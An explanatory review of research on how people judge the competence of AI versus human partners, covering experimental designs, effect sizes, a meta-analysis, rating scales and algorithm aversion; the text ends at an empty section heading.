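# Perceived Competence of AI and Human Teammates: Trust, Reliance, Coordination and Stress

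## How researchers test what an AI label does

Perceived competence is a person's judgement of how able and effective a partner is at a task. People judge their colleagues this way, and they now also judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise doctors, play alongside people in video games or help them write. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask whether the judgement changes when the partner is an AI. They also ask whether such a change affects, for example, how much people trust the partner, whether they act on its advice, how smoothly the two work together and how good the results are.

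Suppose two people in separate rooms each check a hundred X-ray images of luggage with a partner they cannot see. For each image, the partner sends a verdict, "safe" or "search". Both people receive the same verdicts, including the same mistakes, after the same delay. The experimenter tells one of them that the partner is a person down the corridor and the other that it is an AI. This statement, true or not, is the partner label. If the experimenter randomly assigns many people to the two rooms, any reliable difference between the rooms must come from the label.

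Five things could differ. The first is perceived competence, as people in the "AI" room may think the partner is worse at spotting weapons. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, define perceived competence as an evaluation of the partner's intelligence and knowledge, or of its effectiveness and efficiency. Trust is a willingness to depend on the partner at some risk. Researchers measure subjective trust with a questionnaire and behavioural trust by observing whether people take the risk. Reliance means acting on the partner's decision or advice, here by opening a bag because the partner sent "search". In shared tasks, it is the usual measure of behavioural trust. Coordination is how partners time their actions, share information and adapt to each other. Performance is the result, which here includes weapons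 found, bags opened unnecessarily and minutes spent.

These measures can give different results. A tired participant may think the AI mediocre and follow it anyway. Another may overrule it more often and score just as well, because the AI is right on only half of the images where they disagree. Researchers also classify the measures differently. Zhou and colleagues count reliance under uncertainty as behavioural trust, but they classify advice taking as "social alignment", along with people's tendency to match a partner's speech and movements.

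### The designs and their confounds

The cheapest way to test an AI label is a vignette study, in which participants read a scenario, or look at screenshots or a recording, and report how they would respond. Greussing, Gaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, recommend this method for varying one specific feature of a machine with a large sample. A vignette study can measure perceived competence and stated trust, but not actual reliance or coordination, because participants don't work with a partner. They also may not notice the label, since a "human" and a chatbot look much alike in a picture of a chat window.

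Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Working With AI*. They asked people to imagine a working day in recruiting or research with an AI, which they described to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the first group rated the AI 27.7 on average and the second 30.6. Chance could easily explain this difference, so the descriptions did not detectably change how people saw the AI. People who saw the AI more as a teammate did report more team cohesion (a correlation of 0.80), but this does not show that one causes the other. The questionnaires for these two measures also overlap, since one asks whether the person and AI form a social unit and the other asks whether they have a good relationship.

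In a label-only comparison, participants work with a live partner that behaves identically in both conditions, and only the label differs. For *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, researchers had 500 people in one experiment and 761 in another write captions for a comic photograph with the language model GPT-4. Some knew that it was an AI, while others believed that they were working with a person called Alex. The partner's behaviour also differed a little, because the researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions slightly to make it sound more like a machine or more like a person. *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* uses the same method with chess puzzles and truss design. Results from this kind of comparison can favour the AI label. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged two agents with identical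 performance and rated the artificial one as more competent.

A partner that responds to participants may behave differently under each label, even with the same instructions. A language model, for example, will answer a curt participant differently from a chatty one. If the "AI" label makes people curt, the model's replies will change too, and part of the label's effect will come from those replies.

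Participants must also believe the label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 94.6% of those who saw an AI label believed it, against 89.3% of those who saw a human label on the same AI-written text. Doubt can be more common in conversation. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* presented the same chatbot as a human or as an AI, and excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human. Only the group given the human label lost its sceptics, so the two groups may no longer be alike. The researchers compared the excluded participants with the rest to check whether the exclusions could explain the result.

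In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person poses as the AI, which lets researchers test machines that do not exist yet. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* used expert human coaches posing as an AI because no available system could coach like a professional and any purpose-built one would soon have been out of date. If the same people also appear labelled as human, only the label differs between the conditions. However, the supposed AI still talks, pauses and makes mistakes like a person. Greussing and colleagues therefore want the operator to follow a strict script, which reduces human bias but makes the exchange less natural.

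Other researchers compare a real AI with a real human and tell participants the truth about both. This helps employers choose between the two, but it cannot isolate the label's effect. The table shows why, using the number of participants in each condition of a 2019 experiment from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues.

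| | Participants told "human" | Participants told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 170 | 180 |
| Partner is a bot | 160 | 188 |

Moving along a row changes the label and leaves the kind of partner alone. Moving down a column does the reverse. A truthful comparison has only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and between those both things change. The gap it measures is a sum:

(bot called bot − human called human) = (bot called human − human called human) + (bot called bot − bot called human)

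The first term on the right is the effect of the partner's behaviour, and the second is the effect of the label. Researchers who measure only the total cannot tell how much each effect contributes.

In this experiment, the bots' behavior increased cooperation, while the bot label reduced it. Participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. The bots used a learning algorithm called S++. Regardless of what they believed about their partner, participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Telling participants that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated the bot's advantage. The label made no reliable difference in the first round, but it did in the second and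 third. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 further participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but this changed nothing. Because cooperation in such a game depends on the goodwill people expect as well as on skill, the experiment is better evidence about this experimental design than about perceived competence.

Crossing believed with actual identity is the strongest of the designs, but it only works where an AI can pass for a person, which is easier when partners interact only through a narrow channel, such as typed text or moves in a game. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) uses this design for written relationship advice, and *Teamwork and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* misleads some participants about their partner in a simulated bomb defusal. A looser version withholds the label. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025),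 participants learned only after the task whether their partner was human or AI, so the researchers could compare the actual partner with the perceived one. However, participants' guesses are not randomly assigned, and people who recognise an AI may simply have used AI more. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* therefore advises researchers to distinguish between the real source, the disclosed source and the source people perceive.

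In the studies Zhou and colleagues pooled, participants rated AI partners as less competent than human partners, but trust and task performance were broadly similar. The reviewers included only studies in which the human and the AI had the same role and performed equally well. In one of these, a robot and a person gave feedback on a speech from the same script, and the person had practised matching the robot's pace. But the reviewers allowed voice and appearance to differ, and they included vignettes and Wizard-of-Oz studies. Their results therefore describe partners who performed equally well but could differ in more than their label.

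### What makes a partner a teammate

Researchers often call the AI a "teammate", but the word covers very different jobs. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a pilot's wingman. The pilot's life depends on both. The autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can check, whereas the pilot has to rely on the drone to see a threat and help without an order. The paper lists five elements of a human–machine team. The machine can decide and act for itself, it communicates, it conveys its intentions, it shares with the human a working picture of the task and of each other's strengths, and the work of each depends on the other.

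The last of these, interdependence, is the most usable criterion. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted the experiments in 53 papers on human-AI teams by how work passed between members, who led and who could do what. In the largest group (18 studies, or 34%), one AI makes a recommendation and one person decides, often how to classify an image. The person could do the job alone. In six other studies, the person and the AI need each other. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for example, each handles steps that the other cannot. In four more studies they share one role, as when both drive cars in *Rocket League* and pass the ball back and forth. Hughes and Habli also mention lifespan, since a team usually outlasts a single exchange, but some papers did not state it, so they had to infer it from the task.

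A tool carries out a function that a person directs, an adviser offers a judgement that the person can accept or reject, and a teammate acts on its own towards a shared goal while it and the person adjust to each other. Studies of advisers measure reliance clearly but involve little coordination.

People do not always see the roles the way researchers define them. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey in which about a third of workers who used technology they thought was intelligent regarded it as a teammate. Participants in the study by Hoffmann and colleagues leaned towards "tool" whichever description they had read.

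### How often "team" evidence is about teams

*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence behind the word "team". The researchers mapped 419 records by title and abstract, then chose 86 papers to read in full to cover a wide range of settings, from pairs of one person and one AI to clinics and workplaces. For each paper, coders recorded the kind of evidence, the people involved, who had authority over the AI's output, what was at stake and how clearly the paper reported these details. They had to cite a supporting passage.

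Of 74 papers that first looked like core evidence, 36 no longer did after a full reading. Sixteen could explain a mechanism but did not directly support the claim at issue, 12 were background or theory, and in eight the coders could not tell who had worked with whom. Four other papers were upgraded to core evidence. Of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 described their outcomes or claims in team terms such as "team performance" or "coordination", as did 20 of the 23 papers about several people working as peers. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, which matters because a private hint and a message to the whole group trigger different processes.

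A reviewer who searches for "human-AI teaming" may pool studies that test different things. In one medical paper, endoscopists review videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses work in simulated four-person intensive-care teams with an AI agent. Only the second observes clinicians coordinating with each other. Abstracts are not always enough to tell such studies apart. Shi and colleagues gave two language models the titles and whatever abstracts they could retrieve. All four runs gave the same status to 53 papers, but the full text contradicted 17 of those classifications.

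The counts describe these 86 papers, not the field, because the sample was deliberately varied. The coding also involved a good deal of judgement. Only 24 of the papers had two or more coders, and before a lead researcher settled the differences, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 cases and another pair in 7 of 15. The standard is also strict, because it allows claims about teamwork among people only from studies with several people. Studies that pair one person with one AI are still good evidence about trust, reliance and how the two coordinate, but they cannot show how an AI affects a group.

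### Effect sizes, intervals and Bayes factors

Studies measure trust and competence on different scales, so reviewers convert each result to a common unit. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. Suppose people rate a "human" partner 5.2 out of 7 and an "AI" partner 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1. *g* is then about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time. The figure is 56% for a *g* of 0.2 and 71% for a *g* of 0.8.

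By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and Zhou and colleagues treat 0.1 as negligible. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these thresholds are arbitrary and that even an effect of 0.1 can matter, for example if an intervention reliably lowers suicide rates.

A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. In the experiment on labelled political messages, support for a policy was 1.04 points out of 100 lower with the AI label than with the human label, with an interval from 2.89 points lower to 0.80 points higher. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a two-point drop. The non-significant result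 therefore doesn't show that the two labels have equal effects.

A Bayes factor, unlike that interval, weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none. It is the probability of the data if a difference exists, divided by their probability if none does. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if a difference exists, 1/10 means they are ten times as probable if none does, and 1 means they favour neither. Zhou and colleagues call values between 1/3 and 3 ambiguous, 3 to 10 substantial, 10 to 30 strong and above 100 decisive. For values below 1/3, they apply the same labels to the reciprocal, as evidence for no difference. The Bayes factor also depends on what size of difference the researchers thought plausible beforehand. Zhou and colleagues used a standard assumption that puts half the probability on effects between −0.71 and 0.71, and they repeated the analysis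 with other assumptions to check whether the conclusion changed.

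## How competent people judge AI partners to be

Zhou and colleagues define perceived competence as two judgements, one of what a partner knows and one of how well it does the task. A person might think a partner is knowledgeable but slow, and a questionnaire may measure only one of these judgements.

People can misjudge how competent a partner is. Actual competence is how well the partner performs, measured for example by the share of weapons it finds in a set of luggage images. People often have to guess at it because nobody tells them the right answers. They base their guesses on what they can observe, such as how fluently the partner writes or what it looks like, and on what the experimenter has told them about it.

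Perceived competence also differs from perceived warmth. According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people meeting someone judge whether that person means them well (warmth) and whether the person can act on those intentions (competence). A partner can seem warm but not competent. In *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of an AI that helped a team at work, participants called one version "polite" and "trying to help" but ineffective. The two judgements still affect each other. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), a friendly but incompetent language model frustrated people and seemed less human to them.

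Agency is the capacity to start things intentionally and make one's own decisions. It differs from competence: a pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic but has no agency. Participants in *The New Social Image* saw the AI as more of a teammate when it was more competent, but as less of one when it showed more agency by being proactive. Proactivity accounted for about 10% of the variation in these ratings and competence for about 1%.

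Researchers usually measure perceived competence with a few statements or word pairs on a seven-point scale. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) used five pairs: experienced or inexperienced, expert or inexpert, competent or incompetent, well trained or poorly trained, and informed or uninformed. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) used three statements, including one that the author is knowledgeable about the subject. People answer the items in each set consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers to different items move together, was 0.84 for the word pairs and about 0.9 for the statements.

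Even if people answer the items consistently, the items may not mean the same thing for a person and a machine. "Experienced" and "well trained" describe a career as well as a skill, so someone could rate an AI low on both and still expect it to give the right answer. "Trained" also has a technical meaning for an AI that it doesn't have for a nurse. Some of the difference between the competence scores of an AI and a person may therefore come from the wording.

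### Two scales for cooperation

A partner can be good at its own part of a task and still be hard to work with. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that cover this. Each has a version for AI partners and a version for human partners, which differ only in the word for the partner.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). They include statements that the partner was dependable, kept the respondent informed about its actions and could react to outside guidance. The researchers derived the statements from an existing list of eight qualities of a good partner in joint work. They dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner noticed that the two had different approaches, because answers to it fitted poorly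 with answers to the rest. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each on the team as a whole, the respondent's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

To test the scales, 94 students played *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on limited hints from their partner. Each student played two games with another person and two with each of two programs. One program followed rules derived from human play. The other had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, playing with the rule-based program. After the games but before the questionnaires, the researchers revealed whether a partner was human or artificial.

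| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human | Rule-based program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, overall | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Teaming: the team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the respondent's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated the rule-based program almost as highly as the human. The gap on cooperativity was small but statistically reliable, and chance could explain the gap on overall teaming. The learning program did far worse, scoring 1.3 points below the rule-based program on cooperativity, about three times the gap between the rule-based program and the human. The students knew that both programs were artificial when they rated them, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference. It probably comes from how the programs played. Programs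 that train with a single partner usually make more mistakes with anyone else.

On individual statements, students rated the rule-based program as predictable as the human (3.7 for both) but less able to detect difficulties on the way to the goal (3.4 against 4.2). They rated the learning program 2.1 for dependability, compared with 4.0 for the rule-based program and 4.4 for the human.

The rule-based program and the human played differently, and the students knew which was which when they filled in the questionnaires, so the 0.4-point difference in cooperativity combines the effects of how each partner played and of knowing whether it was human. Cooperativity is also not quite the same as competence. Its average correlation was 0.74 with a standard competence scale and 0.57 with a warmth scale, though Attig and colleagues note that giving people all the questionnaires in one sitting may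 have inflated such figures. The students' ratings of their own contribution hardly changed with the partner. The researchers suspect a flattering self-image, but another possible reason is that *Hanabi* leaves players no way to avoid cooperating.

### The gap across many studies

The best evidence on how people judge AI partners in general is the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, first released in September 2025. They searched four databases in February 2024, screened 11,456 records and found 162 studies that compared human and artificial partners who performed equally well. The artificial partners included robots, virtual humans and chatbots. Zhou and colleagues could pool 146 of the studies, which had about 164 participants on average and yielded 468 effect sizes for 23 kinds of response.

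The table gives the five results that matter most here. A negative *g* means a lower score with the AI.

| Response | Studies | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Bayes factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 23 | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 10,296 | Decisive for a difference |
| Perceived likeability | 28 | −0.352 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 41.4 | Very strong for a difference |
| Subjective trust | 25 | −0.109 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 0.358 | Ambiguous |
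| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 0.077 | Strong for no difference |
| Objective task performance | 23 | 0.008 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 0.062 | Strong for no difference |

Likeability here includes warmth and friendliness. Task performance is the participants' own, for example their accuracy or speed.

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.457 means that the average rating of an AI partner is higher than about 32% of the ratings of human partners. With no gap, the figure would be 50%. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 27% and 38%. The two sets of ratings overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen rating of an AI partner is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human partner about 37% of the time. On a seven-point scale, where individual ratings typically have a standard deviation a little above 1, the gap is about half a point.

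The rows of the table come from different, partly overlapping sets of studies, so the competence and behavioural trust rows may have few participants in common. The averages are compatible with people thinking less of AI partners and still relying on them, but they do not show that any individual who doubted a partner went on to follow it. The reviewers also selected partners who performed equally well, so the last row does not show that AI partners in general are as useful as human ones.

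The confidence interval covers only the average gap, and the gap varies a lot between settings. The reviewers attribute about 78% of the variation among the competence results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. The spread of the true gap can be roughly calculated from the standard error of the average, which is 0.074. If the 23 studies count about equally, the variance of their results is 23 × 0.074², or about 0.13. Taking 78% of that gives 0.10, and the square root, about 0.3, is the standard deviation of the true gap across settings. The true *g* would then lie between about −1.1 and 0.15 in 95% of settings, and people would rate the AI as the more competent partner in roughly one setting in fourteen.

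The studies' settings and participants limit how far the findings apply. All the interactions were between two people or between one person and one machine, and most were single sessions in a laboratory or online. Participants averaged 29 years old and came mostly from Western countries. The reviewers searched only peer-reviewed work in English, which could favour striking results, although their tests found little sign of publication bias. Removing outliers and changing statistical assumptions did not alter the main findings.

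The most serious limit is the age of the pooled studies, which appeared between 2003 and 2024. Most of their artificial partners ran on fixed rules or older machine learning, or had a hidden human operator. The reviewers found some studies of generative AI, which produces text or images, but none met their criteria. They describe their results as a benchmark for the period before generative AI.

### Bodies, screens and the word "AI"

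Zhou and colleagues tested whether features of the study, the participants, the partner, the interaction and the measure explained some of the variation in the competence gap. Only three features did so in both their conventional significance test and their Bayesian one.

| Studies in which | Number | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval | Human ratings below the average AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the AI had a physical body | 13 | −0.669 | −0.82 to −0.52 | 25% |
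| the AI was virtual | 10 | −0.233 | −0.44 to −0.02 | 41% |
| the partners looked different | 15 | −0.614 | −0.76 to −0.47 | 27% |
| the partners looked alike | 8 | −0.170 | −0.43 to 0.09 | 43% |
| contact was face to face | 9 | −0.712 | −0.86 to −0.57 | 24% |
| contact was through a computer | 13 | −0.275 | −0.48 to −0.07 | 39% |

These three effects probably overlap. A robot standing in front of a participant has a physical body, looks different from a person and meets the participant face to face, so the same experiments can produce all three large gaps. The reviewers tested each feature by itself because they had too few studies to separate their effects. A visible machine seems to lower people's opinion of the partner in other respects too. The likeability gap was −0.539 when the partners looked different and −0.062 when they looked alike, and the agency gap was −1.254 face to face and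 −0.367 through a computer.

The eight studies with matched appearance are weak evidence that people judge robots to be less competent and that the word "AI" has little effect by itself. Their interval runs from −0.43, almost the full average gap, to a slight advantage for the AI, so the label could have a substantial effect or none. The partners in these studies may also have differed in more than the label. The reviewers recorded appearance and voice separately, so two partners who looked alike could still sound different. They required equal task performance, which does not guarantee the same phrasing or pauses. Studies were also not randomly assigned to have matched or unmatched partners, so the two groups of studies may differ in their tasks and questionnaires.

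Differences in voice may contribute to the gap, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for bodies, because voice is not among the three features that passed both tests.

Readers of a written text can neither see nor hear its author. In early 2023, Böhm and colleagues gave 1,003 Americans a short text on a problem such as global warming or fake news, written by either a human expert or ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Half the participants learned whether the author was a "human expert" or a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot", and the rest learned nothing about the author. All participants rated the author's competence from 1 to 7.

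| Average competence rating | Author undisclosed | Author disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| AI author | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| Human author | 5.32 | 5.47 |

Readers who were not told who wrote the text rated the AI and the human as equally competent. Readers who were told rated the AI 0.52 points lower than the human, or about 0.46 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the average gap in the meta-analysis. Most of this gap came from a 0.40-point drop in the AI's rating. The human's rating rose by 0.15 points, which could be chance or a small real effect. Readers who were not told leaned slightly towards thinking that a person had written the text, whoever the author was, so the AI's rating may have dropped because disclosure corrected that assumption.

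Because the AI's texts were identical in both groups, disclosure alone caused the drop in its rating. The researchers repeated that part of the experiment with advice on personal goals, such as saving money or quitting smoking. Disclosure lowered the AI's competence rating from 5.67 to 5.24 among 501 people who chose their own topic and from 5.62 to 5.32 among 800 people who received a random one. It did not detectably lower ratings of the text itself in any of the three experiments.

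Labeling a partner "AI" can therefore create a gap in perceived competence even when no robot is present. A physical body probably widens the gap, since the gaps are larger in face-to-face studies, but no experiment described here varies both the label and the body.

### Ratings of newer models

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and many more people have used a chatbot since early 2023. If familiarity or better performance had closed the gap, later studies should show it.

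In July 2025, Landrum and colleagues showed 1,502 American adults three written exchanges in which a patient asks about cholesterol, chest pain or freezing her eggs. They told each participant that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT, and kept the wording of each version the same for all three sources. On a seven-point competence scale, participants rated the human nurse 5.60, ChatGPT 4.88 and the AI nurse 4.82 on average. The difference between the two nurses is 0.58 standard deviations, which places the AI nurse's average above about 28% of the human nurse's ratings.

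That gap is slightly larger than the one from 2023, but the difference is not evidence of a trend, because the studies used different topics and described the human differently. In the nurse experiment, the human's label also implied a licence, which an AI cannot hold, so some of the gap may reflect respect for the qualification. A condition with an unlicensed human adviser would have shown how much. All three sources scored above the midpoint of 4, so people did not think the AI was incompetent. Calling the AI a specialist made no detectable difference.

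The gap also depended on the person judging. Participants who were sceptical of conventional medicine, for example because they thought they understood their health better than most doctors do, rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent (correlation 0.18). Scepticism was not reliably related to the competence ratings of ChatGPT or the human nurse.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found the opposite result. Its 113 participants rated an artificial agent as more competent than a person with identical performance (*d* = 0.70, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.91). The human's qualifications might help explain the difference, because the researchers modelled the accuracy and response times of both on earlier participants, which made the human an ordinary volunteer rather than an expert or a nurse. This *d* is not directly comparable with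 the *g* values above, because its unit is the spread of the differences between each participant's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 76% of participants favoured the artificial agent.

People in these experiments may be comparing the AI with whatever person the label "human" brings to mind, so the same AI may seem less competent beside a nurse than beside a stranger. This explanation remains untested because the two experiments also differ in their tasks. The meta-analysis cannot settle the question because it coded who played the human partner, such as a researcher or an algorithm, but not how qualified participants believed that partner to be.

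Ratings of what AI systems produce have shifted more than ratings of the systems themselves. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, 500 people rated the quality of relationship advice written by a language model at 4.05 on average and advice written by people at 3.46. An AI label lowered the average rating from 3.91 to 3.60, whether a person or the model had written the advice. If the two effects add, correctly labelled AI advice would still score about 0.3 points higher than correctly labelled human advice (0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28). *Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar pattern for personal advice. People said they would rather not receive advice from an AI, but they rated ChatGPT's advice as better than advice from humans, and the advantage shrank when they knew the source.

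The label can matter this much because people have trouble telling AI teammates from human ones without it. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants worked in groups without knowing which teammates were AI. They correctly identified 30.8% of the AI teammates but also mistook 27.6% of the human teammates for AI, a difference of only about three percentage points.

However, a language model can write like a person and still be rated a worse partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs played a communication game, and some pairs included a language model instructed to write like a human. Participants believed this partner was human 59% of the time, and its messages were about as long as a person's. They still rated it below human partners on every question in the exit survey. An "AI" label cannot explain the lower ratings, because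 the players were not shown one. The model's behaviour is the more likely cause, as it was with the learning program in *Hanabi*.

These studies do not show that the gap in perceived competence between humans and partners known to be AI has narrowed since 2023. The gap has reversed in one comparison with an ordinary person, and it has disappeared or reversed for single pieces of writing when readers do not know who wrote them. The nurse experiment tested ChatGPT's reputation more than any particular model, because the researchers chose the advice and attributed it to ChatGPT. Models have improved considerably since July 2025, and people's opinions of them may have changed too.

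## What people expect of a machine, and how errors change it

Most of the competence ratings described so far came after people had worked with a partner or read its advice, so the ratings mix what people expected at the start with what they then saw. Separating the two matters because someone who expects a machine to be flawless may react differently to its first mistake than someone who never trusted it.

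### Three accounts of first expectations

According to the "computers are social actors" account, people apply the same social rules and expectations to machines as to each other, often without thinking about it. For example, in Guo's (2026) master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, one participant built figures out of blocks with a robot and then thanked it for being a teammate. If people generally behave like this, labeling a partner "AI" should make little difference as long as it acts much as a person would.

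A rival account is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) credits this observation to Dzindolet and colleagues (2002). In their experiments, nearly 275 students did a visual detection task. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aids. The researchers explained the mismatch by proposing a "perfect automation schema", a prior belief that machines do not make mistakes. People's schema for each other allows for occasional mistakes caused by tiredness or distraction.

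People may also distrust machines from the start. Guo bases this account on social categorisation, the idea that people more readily trust those they see as members of their own group, and a robot looks and talks like an outsider. A person with this kind of distrust may think a robot is good at its job and still not want to depend on it.

The accounts make different predictions about an AI and a human who perform equally well.

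| Account | Before the first error | After the first error | After long experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social actors | Both start level | Both fall equally | Trust depends on the partner's record, whatever the label |
| Perfect automation schema | The AI starts higher | The AI falls further | The AI's early advantage disappears |
| Distrust from the start | The AI starts lower | The AI falls less | The gap narrows if the AI does well |

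The last account's prediction about the first error is the least certain. Someone who expected little of the AI has little room to lower their opinion of it, so the fall should be small. But a distrustful person might also treat the error as proof that they were right, and their opinion could then fall sharply. A steep fall is therefore poor evidence for the perfect automation schema unless people also rated the AI higher than the human at the start.

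### How one error can cost an AI more

A steep fall can also have an innocent explanation. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone expects a human partner and an AI partner each to be right 95% of the time, and each then makes one mistake.

The person thinks of the human as having a single, slightly uncertain level of skill. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, can represent this belief. Beta(19, 1) is equivalent to having watched the human get 19 answers right and one wrong, so the expected accuracy is 19/20, or 95%. An error adds one to the second number:

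19 / (19 + 2) = 19/21 ≈ 90%

The person's belief about the AI has a different shape. They think it is probably sound, in which case it errs 1% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that it is faulty and errs 40% of the time. The expected accuracy before any error is again about 95%:

(0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.951

A sound AI would rarely make the mistake that the person has just seen, whereas a faulty one often would. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the AI is faulty:

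(0.1 × 0.40) / [(0.1 × 0.40) + (0.9 × 0.01)] = 0.040 / 0.049 ≈ 0.82

The expected accuracy is now:

(0.18 × 0.99) + (0.82 × 0.60) ≈ 67%

The same mistake lowers the person's expectations of the human by about 5 points and of the AI by about 28, although those expectations began equal and the person has nothing against machines. The difference arises entirely because they see the human's error as a slip and the AI's as a likely symptom of a fault that will recur. This belief has some basis, since a program with a bug tends to fail in the same way each time. Someone would react in much the same way to a new colleague's first mistake if they suspected the colleague had lied about their qualifications.

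In the same example, if both partners get every later answer right, the AI overtakes the human after seven answers (94% against 93%), because a faulty machine would probably have failed again by then. A second early error instead leaves the AI at 60% and the human at 86%. Researchers could therefore test for this kind of belief by measuring how quickly trust returns.

People adjust their beliefs less than these formulas require. For *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They compared people's changing estimates of its accuracy with a Beta model like the one used for the human above. The estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the model required. At that rate, the estimate for the AI in the example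 would fall to about 81% and the estimate for the human to about 93%, so the AI would still lose roughly six times as much. The experiment had no human partner, so it cannot show whether people hold differently shaped beliefs about humans and machines.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that errors reduce confidence in machines more than in people comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether to tie their incentives to the future predictions of a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it than those who had not, and they more often bet on the human, who was less accurate. This happened even when they had watched the algorithm beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm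 faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, and called the resulting preference for the human "algorithm aversion".

Suspecting a fault is a weaker excuse for betting against the algorithm here than in the worked example. Even an excellent forecaster is often somewhat wrong, so a missed forecast is weak evidence of a fault. Participants who saw the algorithm forecast more accurately also had direct evidence that it was the better forecaster, and many still bet against it.

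Other researchers have since used the term "algorithm aversion" more loosely. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but that others cite it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. Their title refers to the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. The two findings are compatible, because people can favour an algorithm until they see it fail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts any rejection of correct advice from a decision-support system as algorithm aversion, and reports rates of 45.1% and 44.4% in its two samples. These rates neither confirm nor contradict the 2015 result, since a person can reject correct advice without having seen the system fail, or simply because they trust their own perception.

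Later studies conflict on whether people lose more trust in machines than in humans after an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues for the finding that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of its severity or context. It also cites Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) for the finding that people more readily excuse equivalent mistakes by humans. By contrast, Guo describes an experiment by Alarcon and colleagues in which participants lost trust equally in human and robot teammates, as the social-actors account predicts.

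*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the researchers who named the effect, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A slight change would do little to fix an algorithm they thought was badly flawed, so at least part of the aversion probably comes from a lack of control.

### Recent tests

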